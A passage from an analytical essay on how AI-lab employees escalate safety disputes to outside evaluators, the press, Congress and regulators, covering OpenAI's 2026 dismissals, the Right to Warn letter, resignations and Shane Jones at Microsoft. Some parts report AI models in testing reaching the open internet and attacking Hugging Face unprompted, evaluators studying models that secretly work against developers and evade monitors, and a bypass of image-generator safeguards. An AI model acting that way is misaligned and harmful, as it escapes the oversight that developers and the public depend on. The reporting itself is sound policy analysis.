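|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels and used disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but the use of Signal was not the only reason |
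| Balesni | He used disappearing messages | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed secrets first | The same |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access; she opened one sensitive email by mistake, reported it at once and shared it with nobody | The access itself was not a problem |

OpenAI's comment on Wang makes her case harder to understand. If the company didn't object to the access, it must have objected to something else, perhaps something she did afterwards, but it hasn't said what. Balesni rejects OpenAI's assurance that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. He believes the company dismissed the employees for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

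An employer with poor evidence would keep quiet, but so might one with good evidence, whether to protect an employee's privacy, to avoid a lawsuit or because the evidence contains the secret. Even thezvi, who is critical of OpenAI, accepts that it could have legal, ethical and practical reasons for not explaining. The disappearing messages could have hidden a leak, but their deletion may also have destroyed the best proof that there wasn't one.

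### What followed the dismissals

In their October letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, let its safety researchers keep talking openly with researchers elsewhere, and set clear rules for that contact. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. As thezvi points out, OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the company's later terms for outside evaluators are better evidence of whether it agreed.

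Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called the dismissals "outrageous" within days and promised to demand an explanation. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked him 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and sought a promise from Altman not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

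The lawmakers described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired for sharing information with an outside safety group. They treated a disputed point as settled, since the three deny sharing anything confidential, and Wang reports a different reason for the firings. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote in their letter that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly to ship the models on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar didn't mention those warnings.

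The dismissals brought Congress into a dispute that had involved a few dozen specialists. The lawmakers added their own demands, including that OpenAI keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight is in place. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to the letter.

None of the three appears to have sued either. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but over the Hugging Face attack. According to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed the attack on an internal culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

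### Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 followed a clearer internal dispute. He had written a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign agents from stealing its most important secrets, and he sent it to board members after a security incident. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that managers reprimanded him for this and later told him that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said that year that his concerns had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

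In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi writes that a team found the brainstorming document OpenAI treated as a leak by going through all of Aschenbrenner's communications. Aschenbrenner says the company also complained that he had talked to a think tank and messaged a friend about his view that advanced AI would probably become a government project. He says such conversations were normal at OpenAI. thezvi argues that the leak was at best a pretext if Aschenbrenner's statements are true and complete. That condition matters because most of the detail comes from Aschenbrenner.

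A company that searches everything an employee has written will often find some breach of the rules, so the breach is little evidence of why the company searched. The 2026 inquiry is different because it began with a published leak and investigators questioned other employees too. OpenAI may have dismissed these three because their conduct was worse than their colleagues', or because they were more troublesome critics. Only a comparison with the employees it questioned and kept could show which.

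Aschenbrenner wanted OpenAI to guard its secrets more closely, while Korbak wanted it to show more to an outside investigator. If OpenAI used leaks as a pretext in both cases, it wasn't suppressing a single view about secrecy.

Aschenbrenner could also name the document that OpenAI objected to, which let him defend it in public. In thezvi's view, this made OpenAI look worse and may have influenced how it handled the 2026 dismissals. That is speculation, but it would help explain why the three received so little detail.

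### Secrecy and candour

OpenAI has a serious interest in secrecy even if none of the three leaked anything. A company may spend months finding out which model design works, and a rival that learns the answer can save much of that effort. The useful part may fit into one message, and the company can't take it back once a competitor has it. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, who wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and that such disclosure "probably shouldn't be" protected. Bullock reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the three.

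Secrecy can also improve safety. If a newspaper reports that a less readable design performs much better, other companies may copy it, which would speed up the race that Balesni's proposal was meant to prevent. Pachocki's worry about starting such a race also supports secrecy.

The main argument against so much secrecy is that evaluators can't do their work from documents alone. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A log shows what an agent did during a test, but team members may be the only ones who know that they skipped a second test, or that an engineer argued unsuccessfully that the monitor was unreliable.

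People will volunteer such things only if they think it is safe. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and the colleagues are unnamed. But their fear would make sense, because if the company can dismiss its own technical contact for how he talked to an evaluator, someone without that assignment has even less reason to feel protected. In the earlier formula, the dismissals raised C even for conversations that the company allows.

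Both arguments are strongest here because the trade secret is itself the suspected danger. A ban on discussing architecture is a small obstacle for an evaluator checking whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, but a much larger one if she is worried that the architecture hides the model's reasoning. She can still test a finished model without knowing how it works, for instance by having it misbehave on purpose and counting how often the monitor detects it. But she can't run that test while engineers are still only discussing the design, which is when an objection would be easiest to act on.

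### What embedded evaluators may see

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a time instead of testing a model from outside. After Anthropic committed to such a programme in September 2026, Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". In October Anthropic announced terms that also promised METR "employee-like access", covering hardware, office space, and internal tools and systems. Anthropic said its staff should share information with METR, except for certain categories, including model architectures, that it thought had a high risk of leaking.

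Redwood Research joined METR for the six days of access that OpenAI gave after the Hugging Face attack. In October OpenAI said it had also run a pilot in which researchers from the two groups assessed its safety systems, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects many of the terms.

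| Evaluator at OpenAI | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and some staff | Restrictions on which employees it may talk to and on publishing what they say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from during the run, records of training and tests, monitoring records | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
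| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected tests | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Analysis of model internals on Goodfire's platform | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months, which is more access than outside testers usually get. But Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx said that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed to have permission to talk to employees. As thezvi notes, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

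The restrictions on conversations matter most to an employee who has lost a dispute. Suppose an engineer thinks a monitor failed for a weekend and her manager ignored it. If she approaches Apollo and OpenAI hasn't approved her as a contact, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. She would probably have to identify herself to OpenAI before she could explain the problem to Apollo.

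An employee can explain a concern to Apollo if OpenAI has approved her to do so, but Apollo can publish the claim only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Apollo might find evidence of it in the monitoring records. If it finds nothing and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and say how this limits its conclusions. The rule reasonably stops an evaluator from publishing one person's mistake or grudge as a finding, but it also makes a concern hard to publish when the only evidence is an employee's memory.

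The evaluators won some protection against quiet censorship. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will accept no payment for its pilot and will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can take disagreements directly to the committee. This gives the committee a source of information other than the executives who made the decisions.

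Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, so the public will learn less. Some people at OpenAI and Anthropic want to keep their strongest models for internal use, so the restriction could cover the models that worry staff most.

Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Transluce says it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Korbak calls Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI is quietly abandoning. Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed, recalls that in his last week there he watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why,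 after Altman's promise, there was anything to negotiate.

### Defeat, duty or both

Korbak had argued for giving METR wider access, but OpenAI approved only a limited inquiry and then assigned him to work with METR. According to the losing-faction account, he would have been tempted to show METR more, but his job required him to talk to them anyway. Only the content of his messages could show whether he was continuing the internal argument outside the company, by telling Greenblatt things OpenAI had decided to withhold from METR, or doing what OpenAI had asked, by explaining how to read the logs.

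It is less clear that Balesni had lost a dispute inside the company. He brought Greenblatt's proposal in from outside, which is the reverse of what the losing-faction account predicts. He was able to put his own version to a board member and a senior executive, and no public record shows that anyone rejected it. If The Information was right about Astra, OpenAI had already moved some way towards a design he opposed, so he had lost in practice. But Pachocki disputes the article, and Balesni says the company had approved his conversation with Greenblatt.

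The reason Wang reports concerns an executive's email, so on that basis she doesn't belong in this comparison. She had dissented publicly by signing a letter that called for slower AI development. Aschenbrenner suffered the clearest defeat of the four, but he appealed to the board. He says he sent the document to outside researchers to get their comments, not help with the security dispute.

The whistleblowing account doesn't fit much better, because no one has shown that any of these contacts was a report of wrongdoing to someone with the authority to correct it. Both accounts treat going outside as a step that an employee decides to take after something has gone wrong. But outside contact is often routine for safety researchers, because their co-authors, auditors and critics work elsewhere. After losing a dispute, they may talk to the same people but tell them different things.

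These cases are also a poor sample, because they became public only after OpenAI investigated and dismissed someone. An employee who loses an internal argument and privately tells a friend at METR leaves no record, and neither does one who says nothing. To find out whether losing an argument leads staff to talk to outsiders, someone would have to compare what the same researchers told outsiders before and after they lost. OpenAI's Slack records might show some of this for authorised contacts, but the embedded evaluators can't read them.

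## When do staff turn to journalists and the public?

An employee who talks privately to a researcher at METR can hope that her employer never hears about it, but if she goes public, her employer can see what she says. She also loses most of her control over who joins the dispute, because anyone can read a newspaper or a post on X.

Staff who leak to a journalist usually keep their jobs and stay anonymous. Those who resign and publicly explain why lose both their jobs and their anonymity, but they may reveal nothing confidential. Those who sign an open letter keep their jobs and share the exposure with the other signatories. News reports often don't distinguish between these acts. In June 2024, a New York Times article carried by The Japan Times (2024) described nine current and former OpenAI employees as "blowing the whistle" on a reckless and secretive culture, although the open letter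 at the centre of their campaign revealed no company secrets.

### Gebru's departure from Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the biases and environmental cost of large language models. Google managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had objected to, and wrote that she would work out a leaving date if Google would not meet her conditions. She also criticised the decision and Google's record on diversity in an email to an internal group for women in the research division and their allies. In early December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and said that parts of her email to the group were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

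Gebru wrote on Twitter that Google had fired her, and said she had never resigned. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that she had set conditions for staying and that Google had respected her decision to leave. He said the paper ignored relevant research and was submitted a day before its deadline, when Google required two weeks. Some colleagues answered that Google often approved papers on shorter notice. The two sides largely agree about who wrote what and when, but disagree about whether an offer to leave on certain conditions counts as a resignation.

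Gebru's email to the group and Dean's reply became public within days. They revealed a dispute over who may publish what, but no technical secrets. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition supporting her. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised to staff that her departure had made some of them doubt their place at Google, and promised a review. In February 2021 Google changed its procedures for sensitive departures but did not publish the review's findings. It also dismissed Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, whom it accused of moving confidential files out of the company.

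The paper appeared at a conference that March, and the dispute probably brought it far more readers. Although Gebru lost the argument inside Google, she got much of what she had argued for, which is roughly what Schattschneider would expect when a conflict widens. She didn't get her job back, and it isn't clear that she chose to widen the conflict, since by her account Google had already fired her when she posted.

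### The "Right to Warn" letter

Gebru's dispute was about one paper. The signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* wanted to change the rules for everyone who might have such a dispute. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
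2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. They will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

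The promise about confidential information goes furthest, because it would excuse some leaks. The signatories qualified it by saying that staff should never release secrets unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should try that process before going public. Until then, they wrote, staff should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

The letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. Suppose a board carefully considers an employee's complaint and rejects it. The employee may say the process failed because the danger is still there, while the board may say it worked even though her complaint was rejected. If rejection counts as failure, the promise would protect almost any determined dissenter. If it doesn't, a company could satisfy the condition by hearing complaints without ever acting on them.

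Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two were current or former Google DeepMind staff. Five still worked at one of the companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name, and the other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. This fits the signatories' claim that staff feared retaliation, though people may also hide their names to avoid harassment by strangers.

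At least one signatory had tried to change OpenAI's course from inside. Kokotajlo said he had urged Altman the year before to "pivot to safety" and spend more on safeguards. He recalled that Altman claimed to agree but that very little changed, according to Sherry in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) noted that OpenAI had by then backed down over departing employees' equity. The company also had an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, though The Decoder pointed out that Altman was then a member of the committee. An employee who objected to one of his decisions could have had him hearing the objection. A company hotline also covers only part of what the signatories wanted, since they asked for routes to regulators and an independent body too.

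That summer several senators wrote to OpenAI, citing the New York Times article about the insiders. Their letter (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024) asked, among other things, whether OpenAI still planned to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research, as it had publicly promised. The insiders had asked for a right to speak, but this question was about whether OpenAI was keeping a promise, which is easier for an outsider to check.

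### Three resignations in 2026

In February 2026, two AI researchers left their companies within days of each other and publicly explained why. Zoë Hitzig wrote a New York Times essay about leaving OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted his farewell letter to colleagues on X. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described the people who left that week as some of those whose job was to build safety guardrails. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September.

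| | Hitzig | Sharma | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | OpenAI's decision to test advertisements in ChatGPT | How hard it is for people and organisations to let their values govern their actions | The race between the two companies to build self-improving AI |
| Efforts inside | Research on how OpenAI built and priced its models | Work on safeguards and on internal transparency | No specific complaint in press accounts |
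| What became public | Her argument that advertising would tempt OpenAI to exploit what users confide | A warning that "the world is in peril", without a named incident | A warning that the companies were "gambling with our lives" |
| What the company did | Went ahead with the test, having promised that advertisements would not affect answers | No announced change of policy | No direct reply from Anthropic in the first days |

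All three stated judgements without publishing any documents, test results or model designs. OpenAI had announced the advertisements before Hitzig objected to them, so her readers could assess her argument without relying on undisclosed facts. Sharma's letter is harder to assess because he did not identify an occasion when Anthropic had set its values aside.

Coxon came closest to giving inside information when he said that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. But he was reporting colleagues' opinions, and some of them were saying similar things openly. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to an Associated Press report in Business Day. Balesni, while still at OpenAI, had posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, according to thezvi.

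Of the three, Hitzig fits the losing-faction account best, because she opposed a specific decision and left when OpenAI carried it out. But she acted alone and too late to stop the test from starting. Coxon objected to the direction of a whole industry, and it is hard to say when anyone decided on that direction.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development. Mint reported that two more researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind spoke publicly about the pace of development later that week. It also reported that Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company might consider slowing down, perhaps together with other labs. Unnamed sources passed that remark to the press, so the same news story covered both Coxon's open resignation and an anonymous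 leak.

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, but the posts may not have been the cause. Altman had been talking about pacing development since July, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face hack had contributed to Coxon's resignation. The hack could have led to both the resignation and the new promises. It also helps explain why his warning spread so widely, since the public had just seen an AI system attack a company without anyone telling it to.

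### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees can make a public judgement without resigning, and signing a statement demands much less of them. In July 2026, more than a thousand signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

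The statement had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The statement's website listed 1,171 the next day, and the blogger Simon Willison counted 1,324 by early August. The highest figure, 1,386, comes from Jasmine Wang, who wrote before her dismissal that she "+ 1385 others" had signed.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

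When managers also sign a letter, a signature is weaker evidence that the signer lost an internal dispute. In an invented example, 100 of a company's 1,000 employees have lost a dispute about safety. If management backs a letter, perhaps 30 of those 100 sign, along with 180 of the other 900, so only one signatory in seven lost the dispute. If management opposes the letter, perhaps 15 of the 100 sign, along with 9 of the other 900. The list is much shorter, but more than 60% of the people on it lost the dispute.

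*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask that divides each company's early signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The share was highest at the company whose chief executive had signed. This doesn't prove that his signature encouraged others, since Anthropic may attract more worried people, but the figures don't suggest that signatures came mainly from people at odds with their bosses.

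The request also differed from most internal dissent because the opponents were rival companies and countries. As with Balesni's monitoring proposal, no company wants to hold back alone, so leaders and worried researchers can both want an outside authority to restrain everyone at once. The government had recently shown that it could do this. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting frontier models, and that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Asking Washington to join the conflict is the move Schattschneider described, but here whole companies made it.

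The signatories may still include people who lost an internal argument. The Decoder noted that signatories disagreed among themselves, and some went well beyond the agreed text in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive "we must coordinate to slow down". A comment like that is better evidence of disagreement with management than the signature it accompanies. Signing anonymously may be better evidence too. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the launch-day list, shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Nobody has established why nearly a quarter withheld their names from a statement that their own leaders supported.

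### The warnings about monitoring

On 29 September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had heard a specific warning before the Hugging Face attack and had gone ahead with testing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) names the reporters as Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman. Unlike the letters and resignations, their article relied on leaked internal messages.

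A Times article was the source of the two OpenAI employees' warnings about monitoring that House Democrats later cited. The employees had emailed the warnings, and said OpenAI added no security measures after executives replied that the releases had to stay on schedule. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries the Times article, reports that the Times saw the emails and that the employees lacked permission to speak publicly. It does not identify who supplied the emails or report whether the two had also tried OpenAI's formal channel or the board.

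In a letter of 10 August, lawmakers asked OpenAI whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it about the risk of such an incident, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. OpenAI published its own report on 26 August. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarised the report as showing that the company had missed and failed to act on several signs, which came from the models' behaviour. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reported that an internal team had noticed by 26 May, three months before the report, that models in testing were reaching the open internet.

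According to the follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, OpenAI's 31 August reply left out the emails. The company instead referred the lawmakers to a conference talk, a blog post, its technical reports and the outside investigations. Four weeks later, the newspaper provided the material they had requested.

OpenAI's report gives the warning some support, because the models in the Hugging Face tests had lacked the systems that automatically review and block risky activity. On 29 October OpenAI added that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). A replay overstates how well the monitors work, since their designers knew what had happened. The May episode was also partly a failure to respond. Staff saw the problem but OpenAI did not act on it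 in time, so better monitoring might have produced more alerts that nobody acted on.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but also recognised "a need to move faster". The day before the article appeared, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its own researchers had raised. So internal objections sometimes change the company's decisions, though public incidents over the summer may have made them harder to refuse.

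This leak fits the whistleblowing account better than the other cases do. The employees reported a failure, managers overrode them, and serious harm followed before the story came out. A losing faction that wanted to stop these tests would have gone to the press before the attack. The losing-faction account can still explain why the employees chose a newspaper, and it can explain the delay if they hoped to influence later tests.

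An earlier leak followed a similar course. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date, despite employees' concerns about the schedule. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams (Press Herald, 2024). By then the model had been public for about two months, so the leak could not delay the launch.

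### What publicity can and cannot do

The monitoring emails make the best case for going to the press. Lawmakers had asked the right question, but the answer left out the relevant fact, which a reporter could obtain without anyone's permission. An open letter or a resignation rarely reveals such a fact because it conveys a judgement, though it can still help a reporter by pointing to a problem. Aschenbrenner alluded on a podcast to a security breach at OpenAI, and *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024) later gave details that had not been public.

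Publicity also introduces errors. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote that the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories had urged the government to slow AI development, when they had asked for the means to do so later. Many of them could sign because of that distinction. The simplification did not come only from reporters, since Wang herself described the statement as asking the government "to pace AI development". The Times wrote that OpenAI had "ignored" its two employees, although the same article gave the substance of the executives' reply. An employee who gets no answer has a broken reporting channel, which needs a different remedy from losing an argument to executives who say the schedule matters more.

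Readers of a leak usually can't check such details, because they see only the passages that the source supplied and the reporter chose. The New York Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article disclosed. OpenAI's supporters therefore have a reason to ask what else was in the emails, though the lawsuit doesn't make the emails any less authentic.

A leak can do harm if it explains how a company fails to monitor its models, which could help an attacker, or reveals a design, which could help a rival. Security researchers deal with this problem by telling the company about a flaw, giving it time to make repairs and publishing afterwards. The Times article describes two examples. In July, the security company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's security chief at first called the lengths it had gone to "pretty sad", then apologised, and OpenAI paid $6,500. Another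 group's report made no progress until its author contacted friends at the company. The routine works unevenly, but an outsider who follows it can expect thanks and perhaps a small payment, while an employee who found the same flaw and told a newspaper after the company had done nothing for months could expect an investigation.

The last drawback is that public attention doesn't oblige a company to answer. Google reviewed Gebru's departure and kept the findings private. Anthropic could leave Coxon's posts without a direct reply, even with an audience of 100 million. After OpenAI and Anthropic responded to Rep. Greg Casar's first letters, he complained of their "unwillingness" to provide what Congress had asked for and set a new deadline of 15 September, according to his office. A letter from a member of Congress has a larger audience than a researcher's post, but a company can leave the awkward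 question out of its reply to either.

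## When do staff turn to regulators, legislators and courts?

A company can choose not to answer a letter from legislators, but a regulator, a legislative committee or a court can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or appear as a witness. Some regulators can also seek a fine.

An employee who tells a reporter about a damaging email usually has to supply it, because the reporter can't make the company hand it over. If she tells a regulator, she may only need to say that it exists and who sent it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It can formally demand information from them, and its investigations can end in civil penalties, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

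Reporters and regulators can both keep a source's name confidential, but a reporter has to publish something, and the company can study what she publishes. AIWI describes a February 2026 case in which OpenAI's security team gave a version of ChatGPT access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and compared these with news articles containing leaked information to find out which employees had seen it. A regulator can act on a tip without publishing it. If the regulator demands every safety memo from the past year, the company can't easily tell which memo prompted the demand.

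Legislators in the minority party usually can't issue a subpoena on their own, so the 20 House Democrats who wrote to Altman about the October dismissals couldn't compel him to answer.

### Shane Jones at Microsoft

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, took a concern about an AI product to a regulator under his own name. In late 2023, he found a way around some of the safeguards in DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, while doing his own research. Microsoft used the same model in its image tool, Copilot Designer. The table draws on his letter to Microsoft's board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), and on GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt*.

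| Date | What Jones did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | Reported the flaw to his managers and then, as they instructed, to Microsoft's security incident system | Staff closed the case the same day because it did not seem to affect Microsoft's network or accounts, and suggested OpenAI's website |
| 9 December | Reported it through OpenAI's website | Jones says he got no reply; OpenAI says it investigated immediately |
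| 14 December | Published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3, and told Microsoft | His manager said the legal department demanded that he delete it; he did, and says he never received the promised explanation |
| 30 January 2024 | Wrote to two senators, a congressman and Washington State's attorney general | He met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee in February |
| 14 February | Called on an internal forum for Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer temporarily | The post received more than 70,000 views, but the tool stayed available |
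| 6 March | Wrote to the FTC and to a committee of Microsoft's board | The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter and declined further comment |

In December he had found a way to bypass the safeguards. By March he was also reporting that Copilot Designer produced harmful images even when nobody was trying to bypass safeguards. The prompt "car accident", for example, had produced an image of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car.

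Microsoft and OpenAI both said in January that they had investigated Jones's technique and that it did not bypass their safety systems. Even if they were right, this doesn't address his later complaint about innocent prompts. Microsoft also said it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels", according to *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024). Jones had already used them, and he told the board that the Office of Responsible AI's email address reached five people and that he received no tracking number. A senior manager of Copilot Designer had told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product's team. If that is accurate, the people who could have fixed the tool may never have seen his reports to the office.

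Jones asked the FTC for much less than he had asked of Microsoft. He had urged the company to withdraw the tool and, when it refused, to add warnings and change its Android rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". He asked the FTC to help educate the public about the risks. He also accused Microsoft of marketing the tool to everyone while knowing about its problems. That accusation might interest the FTC, which polices deceptive practices, but he did not identify a law that the company had broken.

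Two days after the letter, The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported that the tool now blocked several of the prompts, including "pro choice". It also blocked requests for images of children playing with assault rifles, but still produced images of violent car crashes. The FTC could hardly have investigated in two days. CNBC had been first to report on the letters and had reproduced some of the images, so publicity is a more likely cause of the changes than fear of a penalty.

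Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer, and it isn't publicly known whether the FTC acted on any of Jones's requests, according to AIWI's *Shane Jones*. He was still working at Microsoft when AIWI wrote its case study. His behaviour is close to what Near and Miceli would predict, since he acted alone, started inside the company and tried a new recipient each time the last one failed to act.

### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

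In June 2024 one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. They alleged that the company's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements illegally discouraged staff from taking concerns to federal regulators. On 1 July they wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, asking the agency to enforce its rules swiftly and aggressively.

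The SEC could punish this without judging whether any AI model was safe. One of its rules forbids impeding anyone from communicating with its staff about a possible securities violation. The SEC has applied the rule to fairly mild restrictions. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over exit agreements that let former employees take part in SEC investigations but made them give up any whistleblower reward, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

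The public learned of the complaint through Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long campaigned against restrictive confidentiality agreements, obtained the July letter. His office said legally protected whistleblowers had provided it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The office then shared it with reporters, and the Washington Post published the story on 13 July. The whistleblowers had therefore reached an agency that could impose a penalty, a senator who could discuss the complaint publicly and a national audience without revealing their names.

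OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, and that it had cancelled its non-disparagement terms in May. On 1 August Grassley (2024) asked Altman for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities since the start of 2023, and whether OpenAI had let them. An employee who has to ask her employer for permission to report it identifies herself by asking. Grassley's staff had requested records twice in July, but his spokeswoman said OpenAI had not yet provided them, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald.

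Five other senators had asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, made that promise in writing, except where the agreement was mutual, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024).

The outcome of the SEC complaint is not public. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). In an earlier, separate inquiry, the SEC had asked senior OpenAI officials to preserve documents, according to a report carried by the American Bankruptcy Institute. People familiar with that inquiry called it a predictable response to the former board's public statement that Altman had not been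 "consistently candid".

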